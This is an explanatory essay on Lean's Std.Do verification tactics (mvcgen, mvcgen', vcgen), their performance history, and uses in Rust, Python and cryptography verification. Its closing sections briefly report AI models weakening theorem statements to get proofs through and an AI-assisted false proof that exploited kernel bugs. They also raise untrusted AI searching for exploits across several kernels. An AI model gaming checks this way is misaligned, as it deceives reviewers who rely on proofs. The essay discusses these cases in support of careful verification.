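Lean's documentation warns of "exponential blowup" and offers an option, `jp`, to avoid this. The name is short for join point, the place where branches come together again. With `jp` on, mvcgen goes through the code after each join point only once, so the formula grows in proportion to the number of branches. The documentation calls this encoding "slightly lossy", which may be why the option is off by default.

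Each step was also slower than necessary. Lean 4.28.0, released in February 2026, introduced a framework called SymM for building tools that step through programs. The Lean Language Reference explains that earlier tools had performance problems because they relied on tactics meant for people writing proofs, such as `apply` and `intros`. These tactics may unfold definitions or work out types, and this extra work hardly matters in a single use but adds up over thousands of steps.

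SymM's version of `intro` does neither. SymM also stores identical expressions only once. When it matches a lemma against a goal, it compares their structure first and leaves harder parts, such as bound variables, for a second pass. If a step produces several goals, they can all start from the facts grind has already derived.

### A hundred times faster, on some benchmarks

In June, Lean 4.31.0 introduced mvcgen', a complete rewrite of mvcgen on top of SymM. The basic procedure is still the same. The Lean community's *Lean.Elab.Tactic.Do.Internal.VCGen.Driver* describes how the tactic takes goals from a queue one at a time and breaks each down until only invariants and verification conditions are left. According to Lean's overview of the code, the tactic also caches the rules it builds from specification lemmas, so it doesn't have to prepare a lemma again at every call.

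The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026) reports that mvcgen' can be over 100 times faster than mvcgen "for some synthetic benchmarks", but it doesn't name the programs or give any timings. Such a speedup is believable for a program with thousands of simple steps, where the old overhead would dominate. The gain on ordinary proofs is much harder to estimate, because generating the verification conditions is only part of the work. If a proof takes ten seconds and mvcgen accounts for two of them, a 100-fold speedup of mvcgen still leaves about eight seconds for grind and the kernel.

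Making each step faster does not prevent exponential growth. If each additional `if` doubles the work, a tactic that is a hundred times faster can handle only six or seven more of them in the same time, since 2⁷ is 128. The first version of mvcgen' also lacked the sharing of join points that `jp` provides in mvcgen, as well as local specifications, which the next release added.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.0* (2026), the developers changed mvcgen' to handle programs beginning with a type-class operation, such as a general addition, but reverted the change because of "large performance regressions" that their benchmarks had missed before the merge. The same release includes a second version of the feature. A related change stopped mvcgen' from normalising the whole program expression whenever it unfolded one of these operations. In a program with 1,000 such operations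 in sequence, processing all the remaining operations at each step means handling about 500,000 in total instead of 1,000.

Version 4.32.0 may also have sped up the rest of the proof, because a `grind` step after `with` now shares its record of known equalities with `mvcgen'` instead of building one from scratch. The release notes give no timings for complete proofs.

### While loops

At first mvcgen couldn't handle `while` loops, because Lean defined them with a partial function, which Lean doesn't require to terminate. Proofs can't unfold the definition of such a function, so nobody could prove even that a loop is the same as one iteration followed by the rest of the loop. Lean 4.31.0 replaced the definition with `whileM`, for which this can be proved. Existing `while` and `repeat` loops work as before.

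To verify a `while` loop, the user supplies an invariant and a measure, originally a natural number that gets smaller with every iteration. For example:

```lean
let mut i := n
let mut out := 0
while i > 0 do
  out := out + 2
  i := i - 1
return out
```

The proof can use i as the measure and `out + 2 * i = 2 * n` as the invariant. For n = 3, the pair (i, `out`) goes through (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6), and `out + 2 * i` is 6 each time. When the loop ends, i is 0, so `out` is 2n. The proof also shows that the loop terminates, because a natural number can't decrease forever.

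The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) extends this to any measure whose order has no infinite descent. For example, the measure can be a pair (i, j) that decreases if i decreases, or if i stays the same and j decreases. Going from (2, 0) to (1, 9) is then a decrease, which helps with loops that reset an inner counter. The measure can also depend on the monad's state, such as n − s for a loop that counts the state s up to n.

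### Specifications inside the program

By version 4.34.0, mvcgen' had become vcgen, and users no longer had to keep specifications and invariants apart from the code. This example, adapted from the release notes, adds up a list in the state of a monad:

```lean
def sumIntoState (nums : List Nat) : StateM Nat Unit
    requires t => t = 0
    ensures _ t => t = nums.sum
  := do
  for n in nums invariant pref _ t => t = pref.sum do
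    modify (· + n)
```

`requires` gives the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition. The invariant is the same as for `mySum`, except that the total is now the state `t`. It also refers directly to `pref`, the list of elements already read, because vcgen has replaced the cursor with two plain lists. The precondition is needed because if the state started at 5, the list [3, 1, 4] would leave it at 13 instead of 8.

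vcgen proves the contract automatically if it can. Otherwise the user adds the missing proofs at the end of the definition, under `where finally`. In another example from the Lean Language Reference, a function adds up twice each element of a list and promises that the result is 2k for some k. The invariant says that the running total leaves no remainder when divided by 2. vcgen doesn't find k by itself, so the user supplies it as half the total, and Lean's arithmetic tactic does the rest.

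An `assert` clause states a fact that must hold at a given point in the program. vcgen has to prove the fact, and the clause does nothing when the program runs. Invariants also work for loops over hash maps, tree maps, ranges and several other collections. To inspect a proof halfway, users can write `until` followed by a pattern. The notes for 4.32.0 illustrate this with a function that adds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a number n in five calls. If vcgen stops before the call that adds 4, it has handled the first three calls and the current value is n + 6. A second use of the tactic handles the rest of the program.

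### Two tactics side by side

According to the June 2026 release notes, mvcgen' "will soon replace mvcgen". In September vcgen was still changing quickly. Version 4.34.0 made more than a dozen changes to it, many of them fixes. For instance, vcgen had failed if an ordinary `have` step came before it in the proof, and a cached rule could be too specific to the first program it matched to work on the next. The contract clauses also came with a warning that they were experimental. The old tactic, mvcgen, was still receiving fixes, and the same release enabled both tactics to split a kind of `match` that neither could split before.

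The developers planned a major release of vcgen for version 4.35.0, according to the notes for 4.34.0. Version 4.35.0 came out on 12 October. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026), dated 18 November, has chapters on both vcgen and mvcgen, with vcgen first. Its table of contents doesn't label mvcgen as deprecated. This doesn't show whether the developers now advise against using mvcgen, but they still documented it five months after announcing its replacement.

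## Outside use and the FRO's case for verified software

In January 2026, de Moura listed the FRO's goals for software verification that year, with the overall aim of making Lean "the best platform for verified software". The goals included the SymM framework and contracts in do-notation for "Dafny-style verification". The FRO had released both by September.

### The case for Lean

De Moura said in January that AI systems are good at generating code, but that people also need a reason to trust the code, and a proof gives them one. In Lean, the program, the specification and the proof are all in the same language. De Moura summed this up as "No translation layer" in his talk *Lean* (2026), in Minnesota in March. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the kernel, about 8,000 lines of C++, checks it. Users who doubt the kernel can export the proof and run it through kernels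 written by other people.

De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a project that Kim Morrison leads. A general-purpose AI converted the C compression library zlib to Lean, passed the test suite, and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The theorem covers every compression level and all inputs smaller than one gibibyte. It is stated as an equation rather than a Hoare triple, but the AI may still have used mvcgen, since the theorem about `mySum` is also an equation and its proof uses mvcgen. In his talks, de Moura doesn't credit Std.Do with any part of lean-zip.

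By November he was also arguing that proofs could make programming with AI faster, because an agent can optimise code more aggressively if it has to prove the same theorem about the new version (Lorica, *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, 2026).

Std.Do covers one part of this programme, imperative code written in Lean itself. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura described Hoare triples and the automation around them as a way to keep proofs modular. In Lean's slides of June 2026, the FRO listed mvcgen, along with Aeneas and Velvet, among the Lean tools that generate verification conditions. It conceded that this approach "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants, and SymM was its response to that problem.

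### Rust through Hax and Aeneas

Most software that companies want to verify is not written in Lean, so it has to be translated. Hax and Aeneas translate Rust, whose compiler restricts which parts of a program may modify a piece of memory. These restrictions let the tools turn much Rust code into Lean functions without pointers.

Hax is the clearest case of outside use. Graf wrote in Alama's thread in November 2025 that Hax builds on Std.Do and generates its verification conditions with mvcgen. The known results in Lean are modest. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* lists a check that a piece of data belongs to a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) and a 32-bit addition with carry. The company credits `bv_decide`, Lean's solver for bit-level arithmetic, for the addition result. Hax's best-known proofs are about libcrux, a cryptographic library used in Firefox,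 Signal and OpenSSH, but they use F* instead of Lean and so provide no evidence about mvcgen.

Aeneas kept its own tactics. In the same thread, Graf reported that Son Ho was looking into Std.Do, but warned that someone would have to port Aeneas's sophisticated tactics. Shaowei Lin wrote that two groups verifying Rust, at BAIF and Galois, were using an "Aeneas-to-mvcgen transpiler". Ten months later, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) described a large project that still used Aeneas's own tactics in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. They consider these tactics similar to those in other Lean frameworks, but tuned to translated Rust.

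One of their examples computes x mod 3329 without division, for any x below 6658. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, divides by 2³² with a bit shift, multiplies the result by 3329, and subtracts that from x. For x = 5000, the shift leaves 1, and 5000 − 3329 = 1671. Since Rust integers have a fixed size, any of these operations could overflow, so the Lean version runs in a monad that can fail. The tactic `step*` goes through the operations one at a time, using a proved specification for each. It leaves three conditions to prove: the second multiplication doesn't overflow, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the result is x mod 3329. mvcgen works in much the same way.

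With these tactics and AI agents that wrote most of the proofs, the team verified about 16,700 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Some of that code is experimental and Microsoft doesn't ship it. One bug was in a function meant to return 255 if two arrays are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines the differences between the arrays into one number, subtracts 1 and shifts the result right by 8 bits instead of 16. If the combined difference is 257, the function returns 1 instead of 0. The project is strong evidence that this style of proof works on production code, but it relied on Aeneas's tactics rather than Std.Do.

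### Cryptography with probability 1

VCVio is a Lean library for reasoning about cryptographic programs that make random choices. Its own weakest preconditions have numerical values, and Verified zkEVM's *VCVio.ProgramLogic.Unary.StdDoBridge* connects a restricted version of them to Std.Do. In this version, the weakest precondition for a postcondition Q is true only if Q holds with probability 1.

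The restriction makes the logic conjunctive, as Std.Do requires, because if two facts are each certain, their conjunction is certain too. A lower threshold would break this. At ½, for example, a fair coin would satisfy "heads" and "tails" separately but never both.

The bridge can therefore express that decryption always recovers the message, whatever random numbers the program draws. But much of cryptography depends on statements the bridge can't express, such as that an attacker guesses a secret bit with probability only slightly above ½. VCVio users need the numerical logic for these.

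Within its limits, mvcgen can handle programs that cache or log the answers to random queries. The developers had to add a second specification lemma for queries because Lean represents a query inside a do-block slightly differently from one outside it. The two forms mean the same thing, but mvcgen looks up lemmas by form.

### Python through PastaLean

*PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) describes a translator from Python to Lean that uses both mvcgen and vcgen. A developer or an AI model writes the contract in Python, and the translator turns it into a Lean theorem. The translator follows fixed rules instead of using a language model, which might translate a faulty program into a correct one.

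PastaLean produces two Lean versions of each program, one to run and one for proofs. Gupta and colleagues tested the translation on three collections of programming problems:

| Collection | Programs | Translations that type-check | Tests with the same answer as Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 151 (92.1%) | 7,007 of 7,007 |
| LeetCode | 2,589 | 2,391 (92.4%) | 208,736 of 215,126 |
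| LiveCodeBench | 476 | 469 (98.5%) | 10,213 of 10,213 |

None of these figures is a count of proofs. A translation that type-checks is only a program that someone could now try to verify. Gupta and colleagues present complete proofs for only five HumanEval problems, and they describe their proof automation as "best-effort".

The more interesting result for Std.Do is PastaLean's support for pointers. In Python, `b = a` gives a list a second name, so appending to `b` also changes `a`. PastaLean's default translation treats the two as separate copies and gets such programs wrong. An optional mode represents the heap as a map from addresses to values and states specifications in separation logic. In one example, the specification of a method that moves a point mentions only that point. A caller that also holds a second point can use this specification, and vcgen automatically carries the facts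 about the second point across the call. Graf had left heaps out of the 2025 design, so this is a good sign that the more general version is useful outside the FRO. The published example is tiny, though, so we can't judge from it how well the method handles large, heavily interlinked data structures.

### Languages represented as syntax trees

Hax, Aeneas and PastaLean all produce shallow embeddings, in which the translated program is an ordinary Lean function. Boole, which Alama expected CSLib to adopt, and Strata, a platform for defining programming languages in Lean, represent programs as syntax trees. The difference looks like this:

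```lean
-- Shallow: a step in a Lean do-block
x := x + 1

-- Deep: a piece of data that describes the same step
Cmd.set "x" (.add (.var "x") (.lit 1))
```

Lean turns the do-block into monadic operations for which mvcgen has rules. But mvcgen can't analyse the tree on the last line until someone defines what each kind of command does, for instance by writing an interpreter that runs the commands in a state monad. Graf said in November 2025 that Boole had no such translation when he last checked, and that the same condition applied to Strata.

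The redesigned `WP` class no longer requires a monad, but these definitions are still needed. Strata also has its own verification method. According to Gupta and colleagues, it compiles Python to an intermediate language, Laurel, and then to verification conditions for SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas automatically.

### Evidence about Lean in general

Several of the most impressive results from 2026 support de Moura's claims about Lean and AI without testing Std.Do. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built an AI prover on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. They gave it 2,000 statements about Rust programs that Aeneas had translated, with 30 minutes for each, and it proved 1,054. The other 946 may not all be failures, because their system deliberately generates some false statements. The prover worked on Aeneas's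 version of the code, so the result doesn't show how well mvcgen works.

Adam Langley's experience is closer to the problem Std.Do is meant to solve. In *We have proof automation now* (2026), Langley describes how language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of a table used to decompress Zstandard files. One property was that for each symbol and each target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to the target. The models had to change the program first, because Langley had used "too much `Id.run`" and imperative code was harder to prove things about. Langley doesn't mention Std.Do, so we don't know whether the models tried it. The episode shows that something like mvcgen was still needed in July 2026, almost a year after its release.

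Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, compares Lean with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, by writing a bitset in both. A bitset stores a set of small numbers as bits in 64-bit words. For numbers below 100, it needs two words, and the 28 spare bits must stay zero. In Lean, the bitset's type includes the number of words, and the structure carries a proof that the spare bits are zero. In Verus, Crichton states both conditions separately and adds annotations that control how the solver uses them. Verus also has different languages for specifications and programs, so a function needs a special marker before it can appear in both. This supports the FRO's case for a single language.

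The comparison favours Verus on memory use, because the Rust version stores its words directly in an array while the Lean version stores each one as a separate object. Crichton's Lean definitions rely on types and `grind`, not Std.Do, so the comparison doesn't compare mvcgen with Verus. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype made with Microsoft Research, uses Verus to check code that AI agents write.

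De Moura also cites a verified compiler for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The project has about 200,000 lines of Lean and aims to prove that compiling a program preserves its meaning. He doesn't mention Std.Do in connection with it either.

### What a proof leaves open

A program can meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification is wrong. The specification of `mkFresh`, for example, also accepts a function that lowers the limit. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions.

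Ho and colleagues have the most developed reply. They copy cryptographic standards into Lean almost line by line, often as do-blocks with loops, and run the result on official test data. They also prove general properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Reviewers then read about 2,800 lines of core specification and the main theorems, and can skip the 125,000 lines of proof. They still have to check the theorem statements carefully, because AI models sometimes weaken them to get a proof through. This works well for cryptography, where a published standard defines what the program should do. Most software has no such standard, so its developers have to decide what to prove.

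When a program is translated into Lean from another language, users must also trust the translation. Ho and colleagues list Aeneas and its front end, Charon, among the things they assume to be correct. Ganguly and colleagues accept a program only if the Rust and Lean versions give the same output on every test. Gupta and colleagues argue that a mistake in PastaLean is very unlikely to turn an incorrect Python program into a correct Lean one. That is plausible for random mistakes, but less so for systematic differences. For example, the Lean version that PastaLean produces for proofs uses exact real numbers where Python uses rounded ones, so users can prove that 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 even though it is false in Python.

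For programs written in Lean, mvcgen has an advantage over tools that generate verification conditions outside Lean, because its users don't have to trust the code that generates the conditions. Lean's kernel checks the whole argument from the conditions back to the program. In November, Langley (2026), in *Proof automation in a language*, described an experimental language that sends its verification conditions to Lean for proof. Langley notes that its users have to trust the part of the compiler that produces those conditions.

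The compiler and runtime remain outside the proof in either case. A fuzzing campaign, which feeds a program random and malformed inputs, ran a verified Lean program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code. It did find a denial-of-service bug in behaviour that the specification left out, and a memory error in Lean's runtime. *who watches the watchers* traces the memory error to an integer overflow. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then reads a file into a buffer that is far too small. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this.

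Such bugs can also affect proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the string function fixed in Lean 4.34.0 had allowed a nonsensical proof of the theorem to appear checked. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and stressed that it was not in the kernel.

### Kernel bugs and new kernels

The kernel also had bugs. On 22 July 2026, the FRO fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.1 (2026), exploiting it required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get a false theorem accepted in simpler ways.

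A more serious case followed within days, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain data types, and the FRO released a fix on 28 July. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but the proof also exploited an unrelated one in nanoda (Lean 4.32.2 release notes, 2026). De Moura responded, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

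The incident exposed a weakness in the argument for multiple kernels. In January, de Moura had reasoned that if several kernels accept a proof, a bug affecting all of them is very unlikely. This argument is good for honest mistakes but weaker against an AI system searching for exploits, because one proof can target a different bug in each kernel. A programmer using mvcgen is unlikely to trigger such a combination by accident, but someone checking proofs from an untrusted AI has to consider it.

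The FRO responded by shipping Lean 4.35.0 with four additional kernels and a command that checks a project with all of them. De Moura (2026) announced this in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of the kernels, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent under the supervision of Joachim Breitner at the FRO. Consistency here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of "false" if the set theory is consistent. It is also fast, checking Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

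The proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on. To reduce the risk from bugs there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved with Aeneas that the new kernel, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's. De Moura doesn't mention Std.Do in his account of either kernel.

Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Users can recheck the proof with the other kernels, but de Moura warns that the current method of external checking doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects, some of which now exceed ten million lines. The FRO is working on incremental checks and a more compact export format.
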